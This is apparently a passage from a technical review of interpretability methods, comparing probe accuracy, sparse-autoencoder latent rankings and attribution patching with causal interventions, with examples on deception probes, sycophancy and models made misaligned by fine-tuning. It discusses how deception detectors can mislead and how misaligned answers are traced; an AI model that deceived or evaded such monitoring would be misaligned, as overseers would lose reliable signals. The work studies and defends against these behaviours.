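Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark that scores steered answers on whether they contain the concept, read fluently and follow the instruction. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the published results for autoencoders. Their own unfiltered run is a fairer baseline. Compared with that run, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31, increases of 86 and 21 percent. The filtered averages include only the latents that passed,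 so some of the increase may come from leaving out difficult concepts. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored more than 1.07 in both cases.

The output score comes from an intervention, but it is still a screen and can miss latents that would steer well. It checks only the next word after one neutral phrase, so a latent that makes a whole answer sarcastic could fail. Latents in middle layers, where OpenAI found its persona latents, also tend to score low on both measures.

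### Why observed activations cannot settle an effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain mathematically why a latent's score may not match its effect on the model's output. In one example, the prompt was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI, a statistical method that allows for dependence between latents, selected 39 latents as important for this type of task. Removing the latent it ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", which was 0.349. Removing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates the problem.

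Their first result concerns directions in which the data never vary. Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, and x₂ equals 5 on every prompt. Two possible output functions are:

F(x) = 3x₁

G(x) = 3x₁ + 100(x₂ − 5)

F and G agree on every prompt, so any correlation, probe or significance test gives the same result for both. But raising x₂ by one unit changes F by 0 and G by 100. Replacing 100 with another number can make the effect any size, positive or negative. The oxygen around the gas grill is an everyday example because it never runs short.

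In general, let V be the set of directions that can be built from differences between observed activations, and let ζ be a direction perpendicular to all of them. Adding ζ · (x − x₁) to the output function, where x₁ is one of the observed activations, leaves the output on every observed prompt unchanged. But it changes the average effect of the edits by u · ζ, where u is the average edit. The observations are therefore compatible with any average effect unless u lies within V.

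This applied to almost every steering edit in the experiments. To keep differences between answers from dominating the results, Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so the activations in a group varied in at most 10 directions out of hundreds or thousands. In the median case, nearly all of the steering edit lay outside those directions. With a larger sample, the activations would vary in more directions.

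The theorem treats every such output function as possible. A real network has only one, and training may make its response in unobserved directions resemble its response in observed ones. Correlations can therefore still help predict the effect of an intervention, though they cannot guarantee it. Researchers with access to the network can calculate the missing information from its gradients.

### Three sources of error

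Guo and colleagues next ask how far wrong a linear prediction from observations can be. Their *attribution* is the first-order effect of an edit, averaged over prompts:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Here H is the activations, Δ(H) the edit and ∇F(H) the gradient of the output. The rival prediction comes from a probe, in this case a regression of the output on how strongly the activations at the last token point in the latent's direction. Multiplying its slope by the average edit along that direction gives the probe-implied change ρ. The difference has exactly three parts:

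ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The *Stein residual* can arise when the output is a curved function of the activations. If F = x³ and x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the regression slope is 1, but the gradient, 3x², averages 2. For an edit that raises x by one unit, the residual is 1 − 2 = −1. The residual is zero when the output is linear or the activations have a full-dimensional Gaussian distribution.

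The *omitted-variable term* arises when other coordinates that affect the output vary along with the latent, but the edit does not change them. Suppose the activations are (X, X) and the output depends only on the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate predicts that raising it has an effect of 1, but the real effect is zero. Masking is the opposite case. In the earlier example of a drug with benefit b that doctors give mainly to their sickest patients, the attribution is b and the probe-implied change is zero, so this term equals −b.

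The *edit–gradient covariance* arises when the size of an edit varies with the output's sensitivity to it. Suppose a latent's activation is 1 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and the output's sensitivity to the latent is 2 on the first half and 0 on the second. Ablating the latent makes an average edit of −0.5, and the average sensitivity is 1, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated effect of −0.5. But the average of the per-prompt products is −1, so the covariance is −0.5. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so its covariance is zero.

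A probe that reads only the last token can miss a latent that has a strong effect through earlier tokens. If the latent is never active at the last token, ablating it changes nothing there, so the probe implies no effect. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, between 29 and 37 percent of the latents that FDFI selected had a probe-implied change of practically zero but a non-negligible attribution. Almost all of these were never active at the last token. FDFI could select them because its input averages over tokens. OpenAI's ranking also averaged over tokens, so it avoids this error.

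### Gradients against probes in four models

Guo and colleagues experimented on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one autoencoder at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks included antonyms, repeated patterns, simple arithmetic, and naming capitals and languages. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755.

For the latents that FDFI selected, the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6 percent as large as the probe's slope. In a separate set of latents chosen for large slopes, the researchers steered by a quarter of a standard deviation and measured the effect. The attribution matched the measured effect almost exactly, while the slope was too large by a factor of roughly 130 to 400 in the medians.

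The scores also ranked the latents in the wrong order, which dividing every score by 200 would not change. Guo and colleagues moved each of FDFI's candidate latents by its own maximum activation to find the one with the largest steering effect. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the attribution ranked that latent first 16 times, FDFI's own statistic 3 times and the probe's slope once. At five times this strength, the attribution differed from the measured effect by more than half in most cases.

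| Model | Correct sign of ablation effect: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Advantage of attribution over probe slope | Advantage over FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.454 | 0.290 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.506 | −0.209 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 2.137 | 1.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.309 | 0.206 |

The sign columns cover single-latent ablations that had some effect. The probes' scores of 17 to 35 percent look worse than a coin toss, partly because a prediction of exactly zero counted as wrong. The Llama results come from only 23 latent-task pairs.

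The last two columns come from a test that is closer to a screen. Each method chose up to ten latents per task using one part of the data, and the researchers ablated each set together on held-out prompts. The numbers are differences in the size of the average effect, in standard deviations of the output. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in every combination of model and task. This is strong evidence against using simple correlational rankings to choose what to ablate, although Guo and colleagues specified this comparison only after seeing their main results.

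It is weaker evidence against observational scores as a class. FDFI uses only observed activations and outputs, and on Gemma-2-2B the sets it chose had larger average effects than those chosen by attribution. A 2026 audit of matched autoencoder features also found that match quality correlated with causal specificity at r = 0.657, which is about 43 percent of variance explained. In the weaker autoencoder, though, 17 of the 22 matches were inert. Those are false positives, and they don't show how many latents with poor matches have strong effects.

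### What can steer a model and what does

A latent that produces a behaviour when researchers amplify it may normally play no part in that behaviour. A latent's contribution to a change in behaviour is approximately its change in activation multiplied by its effect per unit of activation. The four latents below are hypothetical, and fine-tuning does not change their effects per unit.

| Latent | Change in activation | Effect on misbehaviour per unit | Contribution to misbehaviour |
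|---|---|---|---|
| Correlate | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unused control | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Driver | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Protector | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Ranking latents by rise in activation puts the correlate first and the protector last, while ranking them by effect per unit puts the unused control first. Only the product of the two measures identifies the two latents that changed the behaviour. Dropping the unused control is a miss for someone who wants to steer the model, but not for someone who wants to explain what fine-tuning did.

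Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, draw the same distinction between latents that could cause an answer and latents that did. They acknowledge that OpenAI's two-step approach may miss the most causally relevant latents, and replace its first step with a product of this kind. For a latent with direction d, activations a, average activations ā and a gradient g of the model's loss on a given answer, the score is:

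δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The first factor measures how much the latent could raise the probability of the answer, and the second measures how far the latent is above its usual level. Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated the score for 35 pairs of good and bad answers that a misaligned model gave to the same prompts, and ranked latents by the difference in score within pairs. This ranking requires only one model, while the older one requires versions of the model from before and after.

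They then steered with the top 100 latents from each ranking. The attribution ranking contained more latents that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second behaviour, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it should not. One latent, linked to provocative and extreme language, ranked first by attribution for both behaviours. It also had the strongest steering effect, raising misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable endorsement by 40 percent.

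Even a successful steering test in both directions does not quite show that a latent mediates the behaviour. OpenAI added a large, fixed push at every token, which may be unlike anything that happens in the fine-tuned model. Subtracting a latent can also counteract misbehaviour that the latent did not cause. A closer test would return the latent in the misaligned model to its level before fine-tuning and measure how much of the misbehaviour disappears. The penalty in *BLOCK-EM* is similar because it holds latents close to their original levels during training, although the rest of the network can adapt around them.

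### Tests of the rejected latents

None of these studies measured what share of the causal latents the first ranking drops. OpenAI tested 1,000 of the rejected latents, those with the largest falls, which brings the number tested from the two rankings to 2,000, or about 0.1 percent of the pool. Those 1,000 came from the far end of the ranking, so testing them is little help in judging the latents in the middle.

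Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with random latents, nearly all of which a screen for strong correlation would reject, and used the typical range of effects as a baseline. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised their 20 random latents together. Both tests indicate that an ordinary rejected latent has little effect. They can't rule out a few hundred latents with strong effects among two million, because a small random sample would almost certainly contain none.

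## Choosing probes by accuracy

A sparse autoencoder supplies a fixed list of latents to rank. Researchers who work with probes have to make their own candidates, usually like this:

1. Collect texts with a label for some property, such as true and false statements.
2. Train a probe on the activations at each layer, token position or attention head (a component that moves information between tokens).
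3. Keep the probes that most accurately label texts outside the training data.
4. Steer the model along a surviving probe's direction, or ablate that direction, and measure the change in the output.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes an early example of choosing probes by accuracy, inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. It trains one probe per attention head and steers only the heads with the most accurate probes. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) instead uses a fixed threshold, steering at a layer only if the steering vector, used as a classifier, has an F1 score above 0.7. The F1 score penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Other researchers use AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random text with the property higher than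 a random text without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

All these scores measure how well activations predict a label, without using the model's output. The output may therefore depend on activations from which a probe cannot read the property.

### Erasing what probes can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, are the usual source for the finding that accuracy need not track use. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and asked whether it uses the grammatical information that probes find in its activations. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed its direction w (scaled to length one) from the activations h:

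h → h − (w · h)w

They then trained another probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94 percent of the words correctly.

| Property | Guessing the commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction afterwards | Word prediction, random directions |
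|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 11% | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 13% | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 32% | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found practically no rank correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how important that property was for word prediction.

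That correlation is weak evidence, because the accuracies are not comparable. Guessing gives 86 percent accuracy for types of name but only 11 percent for grammatical roles. Ranking the properties by their gain over guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 with the drop in word prediction. Six properties are too few to decide between the two results. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since they show directly that a probe can easily detect information that BERT's last step does not use.

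Phrase boundaries are a false positive, but Elazar and colleagues also found a case that the screen would miss. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing coarse part of speech harmed its predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could detect part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Keeping only the layers where probes were most accurate would have excluded layer 3.

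Their method begins with a screen. If a probe does no better than chance, they conclude that the model cannot use the information, so there is nothing to erase. That conclusion is safe only if the probe can detect every form the information might take. For example, if the activations record two coins separately, a linear probe cannot detect whether the coins differ, but a later layer could compute it.

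### A network that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives the clearest example of what the screen misses. Huang and Chang trained a vision transformer, a network that processes images as language models process text, to count between one and ten black shapes on a grid. The network has one token for each tile of the image, plus a summary token that a classifier uses to produce the answer. After training, it made no errors.

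For the causal test, Huang and Chang took an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy without B. They ran the network on both and copied the activations of A's token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. A looks the same in both images, so any change in the answer must come from information in A's token about the rest of the image. In the middle layers, copying from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. They saw the same patterns in 20 pairs of images with various counts.

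They also trained probes at each layer to read the total count, using 1,000 images, 100 for each count. The last column of the table applies a 90 percent accuracy cutoff to these probes' results.

| Site | Probe accuracy | Effect of patching | With a 90% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, early layers | Low | Adding or removing an object's token changes the count | Dropped (miss) |
| Object tokens, middle layers | Rising, but below 90% | Changes the count | Dropped (miss) |
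| Object tokens, final layers | Above 90% | None | Kept (false positive) |
| Summary token, middle layers | Above 90% | None | Kept (false positive) |
| Summary token, final layers | About 90% or more | Changes the count | Kept (correct) |

The screen would have selected three sites for the causal test, which would have confirmed one. The resulting account would have been correct but incomplete, with the summary token determining the answer and the objects' own tokens seeming to have no role.

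Part of this is predictable from the architecture. The classifier takes only the summary token as input, so the object tokens cannot affect the output after the last layer, however much information about the count they contain.

The screen may have missed the middle layers because A's token records only whether the image contains another object. That would be enough to change the answer from 1 to 2, but a probe for the exact count would be right at most 20 percent of the time. It would recognise every image with one object but have to guess among nine equally common counts for the rest. In one of Huang and Chang's further tests, copying a rectangle's activations from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle raised the answer to 2 but never to 3, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, a probe that only had to tell one object from two might have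 passed the screen.

Similar misses occur in language models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 72 task-model pairs. In 10 of them, adding a direction to the activations could make the model perform the task even though the logit lens did not reveal the answer at intermediate layers. The reverse happened in only 3. A trained probe might have done better than the logit lens, so these results don't show how many cases a probe screen would miss.

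### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Researchers who choose a single layer by probe accuracy often get the wrong one for steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) measured both probe accuracy and steering performance for emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images, in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. Bajwa and Poesio measured both for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, where they chose a block of five neighbouring layers to steer.

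| Model and property | Layer with the best probe | Layer or layers with the most effective steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, emotion | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o, emotion | 10 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

Layer 27 is the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni. Steering towards joy there raised the joy that a separate classifier detected in the model's text by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than steering in a random direction did. Steering at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, and steering at four layers together raised it by 0.55. The gap between the two single layers is about sevenfold. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues emphasise compares layer 27 alone with the four layers together.

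Much of this loss comes from keeping only the top layer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the probes reached 95 percent of their peak accuracy by layer 20, so a screen that kept every layer above 95 percent of the peak would have included the best layer for steering. For deception in Llama, AUROC was at least 0.996 from layer 11 to layer 20, a range that contains the whole steering block. Keeping more layers would help less with high stakes and sycophancy, where the best probe came nine or ten layers after the end of the steering block.

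The causal test can also fail at the right layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because probes were close to their most accurate there. Steering along the probe's weights at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, because the effect faded within a few layers. The effect reached the output when the steering covered a range of layers.

The probe's own direction may be the wrong one to test. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

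w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the property, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction fully accounts for Σ and separates the groups well, partly by subtracting noise, as the second brain sensor did. When λ is large, the direction is the difference in averages. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages than the best direction for probing was. Bajwa and Poesio found the same for deception and high stakes but the opposite for sycophancy. A researcher who steers only along the most accurate probe may therefore reject a site that another direction would have confirmed.

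### Inside a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe whose direction does affect the output. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and the model replied "True" or "False". The probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Using an autoencoder with 16,384 latents, they ranked the latents in two ways:

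probe score = |w · dᵢ|

output score = E[|∂M/∂zᵢ|]

Here w is the probe's direction, and dᵢ and zᵢ are the direction and activation of latent i. M measures how strongly the model favours "True" over "False". The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 latents, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated groups of latents and counted how often the model's answer changed. Ablating latents near the top of both rankings changed 13 percent of answers for a group of 16 and 27 percent for a group of 54. Ablating groups of equal size chosen from the probe's ranking alone changed about 6 percent, and ablating random groups changed 1 percent. When they ranked the latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12 percent of answers changed for latents high in both rankings and 8.5 percent for those chosen from the probe's ranking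 alone.

Ablating a larger group of latents did not always have a larger effect. Ablating 96 shared latents changed 31 percent of answers, but ablating all 126 changed only 10 percent, because the last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Testing only the whole group would have understated the effects of its members.

The probe may miss latents that it ranks low but to which the output is sensitive. Tiwari and colleagues did not ablate these as a separate group. Their closest test ablated the 16 latents with the highest output scores, two of which were also in the probe's top 16, and this changed 5.4 percent of answers. That result doesn't show that the probe missed little, because the output score doesn't account for how active a latent is and can be high for latents that are hardly ever active.

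Another of their comparisons does show misses. They selected 16 latents by how much each contributed to the probe's reading on actual statements, which depends on the latent's activation as well as its direction. Ablating these changed 17.6 percent of answers, almost as many as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1 percent). Ablating the top 16 by probe score changed 6.1 percent, and only 3 latents were in both groups. A screen based only on the probe's weights would have missed the other 13, though the group test does not show how many of them matter individually. Selecting by contribution also used no interventions, so in this case a better observational score recovered much of what the probe score missed. The result comes from one layer of one model.

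### Is there a safe cutoff?

Perhaps accuracy is a poor guide only when it is low. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) offer some evidence for this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They asked eight models trivia questions, objected to the correct answers and recorded when a model switched to a wrong one. For each model, they computed a direction as the average difference in activations between cases where it gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question. They had decided in advance to call a direction usable if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and clearly above what shuffled labels produced. They then ablated the directions from three models.

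| Model | AUROC | Answers switched before ablation | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the most accurate direction had a detectable effect. The direction with an accuracy of 0.632 had no detectable effect, even though its accuracy was statistically significant against shuffled labels, so significance alone was not a good reason to expect an effect.

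Three directions are too few to establish a threshold. If accuracy had nothing to do with effectiveness, the one effective direction would still have the highest score a third of the time. Each direction also comes from a different model, so size and training vary along with accuracy. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a drop of 4.8 points, so its direction may work as well as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The AUROC values are also uncertain because they are based on only 61 to 84 questions per model.

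The study provides even less evidence about what the screen misses. Five of the eight models had directions below 0.70, and Aamir and Bin Adil ablated only one of those. They also left out a direction at 0.720, which would have been a useful test just above the cutoff. They decline to recommend a general cutoff.

Broader comparisons give mixed support for ranking by accuracy. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better where the two groups of activations are easier to separate, across several model families and after adjusting for major confounders. In speech recognition models, the relationship depends on the set-up. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) measured the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and steering benefit. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers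 for probing and steering were adjacent. For speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, it was 0.004, and the best layers were 14 apart.

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested whether probe scores predict grammatical ability across 32 language models. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which, and chose the layer for each mainly by probe score. They measured grammatical ability by whether a model assigned a higher probability to grammatical sentences than to similar ungrammatical ones. None of the probes significantly predicted overall performance, and the best explained about 5 percent of the variation between models. Probe scores significantly predicted performance on only one of 13 types of grammar, the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control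 probe for word meanings could also predict a grammar score. These results are a reason not to treat probe accuracy as a measure of grammatical ability, but they cannot show which layers a screen would miss, because the study compared whole models and did not intervene on them.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) intervened on a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly revising two internal states. Probes detected broken Sudoku rules with about 88 percent accuracy and valid maze paths with more than 90 percent. Removing a probe's direction had about the same small effect as removing a random direction, whereas removing one of the two states entirely throughout the computation lowered Sudoku accuracy by 19.3 points.

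One reason may be that the network stores the same information in several directions. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 22 directions from BERT's representations before linear probes stopped detecting the ends of phrases, so removing a single direction may leave most of the information in place. If removing a probe's direction doesn't change the network's output, that is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the property.

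Rodrigues and Kang also ranked autoencoder latents by activation. Ablating the top 50 lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and ablating 50 random latents lowered it by 3.4, so in this network the screen was hardly better than choosing latents at random.

### Detection and intervention

Detecting deception requires only a signal correlated with it, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though smoke does not cause the fire and clearing it will not put the fire out. The signal need not be a cause if it predicts deception as well as a cause would. Preventing deception, however, requires finding something that changes it, and observing activations without intervening on them is not enough to determine what an edit will do.

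*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested whether the same kind of signal could both identify errors and correct them. The study looked at medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the more common type. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model with this kind of signal on 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. The probe's confidence on a question had almost no correlation with the effect of steering on it (−0.002).

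The directions did affect the network's answers, however. Most of the difference between these errors and correct answers was common to all kinds of error, and steering along that common part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Liu's explanation is that the network also uses these directions to answer the questions, so steering along them disrupts the reasoning as well as the error.

A related probe, which predicts whether an answer is correct, still helped decide when the model should withhold the answer. On new questions, its AUROC was 0.610, compared with at most 0.569 for simpler measures of uncertainty. This small advantage did not require the probe's direction to have a causal role.

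A probe can rely on correlation alone for detection, but only on data where the correlation holds. Of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, the one that did best on unfamiliar data had an AUROC of 1.000 on new examples of the kind it was trained on, but only 0.722 on two different collections of deceptive and honest answers. The probe may have learned something that accompanied deception in the training examples but was often absent elsewhere. Testing a probe on different data can expose this problem without intervening on the model.

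## Network components that offset one another

Average activation and probe accuracy can miss a cause because measuring them doesn't involve intervening on the network. Screens based on interventions can also miss causes, because parts of a network can offset one another.

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, called the *residual stream*. The model's last step turns this total into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. A component can influence the answer directly, through what it adds to the total, and indirectly, through later layers that take the total as input. If a later layer subtracts most of what the component added, the component has a large direct effect but a small total effect. Ablating or patching the component measures its total effect, so a screen that uses either method ranks it low.

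### Estimating every effect at once

Exact patching takes one run of the network per component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron candidates in the model Chinchilla 70B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, since they treat each neuron at each token as a separate component. *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

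estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇L(a)

Here a is the component's activation on the original prompt, a′ is its activation on a second prompt, and ∇L(a) is the gradient of the model's loss on the original prompt. Like other forms of attribution, the estimate is exact only if the loss changes linearly with the activation.

Kramár and colleagues use these estimates as a screen. They rank the components by the size of the estimate and then run exact patching only on the top ones. They find two common kinds of false negative.

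The first comes from attention. An attention head computes a score for how much one token should draw on another, then converts it into a weight between 0 and 1. When only one score changes, the weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 and 1. Suppose the second prompt lowers a score from 8 to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. But the slope of the curve at 8 is only 0.00034, so the linear estimate is a drop of 0.0034, about 260 times too small. Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the new attention weight exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

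The second kind comes from opposing effects. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95. The gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect one by 5 percent:

true total = 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05

estimated total = 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025

The estimate is 20 times too small. In general, the percentage error in the total is the percentage error in the indirect term multiplied by the ratio of that term to the total, which is 19 here. If the gradient had understated the indirect effect by 5 percent instead, the estimate would have been 0.0975. That error would do little harm, because it would move the component up the ranking, and exact patching would then correct the estimate.

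### Dropping one layer at a time

Kramár and colleagues' remedy for the second problem, *GradDrop*, breaks up the cancellation by removing some of the paths:

1. Run both prompts and store the activations.
2. Choose a layer and compute the gradients again with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This is equivalent to freezing the layer's output at its original value.
3. Multiply the new gradients by the differences in activation, which gives every component an estimate without the paths through that layer.
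4. Repeat this for each of the network's L layers.
5. For each component, add up the absolute values of the L estimates and divide by L − 1. The divisor is not L because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

With several pairs of prompts, the final score is the average over the pairs.

Suppose the component above is in an 11-layer network and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping its own layer gives 0, dropping the opposing layer gives 1.00, and dropping any of the other nine gives 0.0025. The score is (1.00 + 9 × 0.0025) / 10 = 0.102, about 40 times the original estimate. It is also twice the true total effect, but the screen only has to select the component for testing. The score would be the same if ten later layers each contributed an equal, separate part of the indirect effect.

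Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B, using one prompt about Barcelona and Spain and another about Beijing and China. To check whether cancellation explained the most important false negatives that GradDrop recovered, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with a direct effect.

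The first two neurons fit the explanation well. Other paths must have cancelled at least 81 percent of one neuron's direct effect and 92 percent of the other's. An error of 23 percent or less in the first neuron's indirect term, or 9 percent or less in the second's, could have reduced the estimate to zero. The third neuron has no direct effect to cancel, but two of its indirect paths may have opposed each other, which GradDrop can also reveal.

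GradDrop needs up to L extra backward passes, and it helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. It also doesn't change the second step of the search, exact patching. If a component's true total effect is close to zero, GradDrop may move it up the ranking, but exact patching will then rule it out, just as an experiment on the pill alone would rule out the pill. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that the total effect, which they use as their standard of truth, can itself hide components when later ones compensate for them.

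A more specific test is *path patching*, which lets a change reach only one chosen target. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or cancels it. Patching just the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

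### Backup components and self-repair

Researchers noticed these offsets when ablations did less damage than expected. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Attention heads that they called name movers copy "Mary" to the end. When the team ablated these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, did more of the copying.

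In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recalling facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70 percent of the drop in the answer's logit. They occurred even though the model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout causes backups.

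McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that two different mechanisms can produce the same result. Let y = x + f, where x normally equals some input u. The second term can take either of two forms:

erasure: f = −x

self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Since y is always 0 under erasure and always u under self-repair, setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, and this ablation would miss x. But under erasure the opposing signal was present before the ablation and disappeared with x, while under self-repair a replacement appeared only afterward.

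Backups are a form of redundancy, which can defeat a search that tests components one at a time. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that is active if A or B is active. Corrupting only one of A and B changes nothing, because the other still activates C. A screen based on single ablations therefore drops both, although corrupting them together would break the behaviour. The opposite test, copying the normal activation of either A or B into a run on the corrupted prompt, restores the behaviour and so finds both. If C instead needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does nothing. A search that uses only one of these tests will therefore miss one of the two kinds of cause.

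In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating individual heads in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

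The study found two mechanisms that partly offset the removal of a head. The first is normalisation. The model divides the residual stream by its overall size before computing the logits, and removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger. On average, this offset roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect. The second, *anti-erasure*, matches the first case in the toy model. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons produced much of this effect for any one token, but they varied from token to token. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the tokens examined.

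The amount of repair also varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model predicted better after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They were not very worried about its effect on searches for circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and remain visible even when self-repair hides most of their effect. A screen is more likely to drop components near its cutoff, especially if later layers compensate for some of them much more than for others.

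### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, which is that some components always oppose an important signal and an ablation merely removes what they were opposing. They tested this by varying the signal in steps, because a single ablation gives only one data point. A component that switches on only as a backup should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while one that always opposes the signal should respond in proportion to it.

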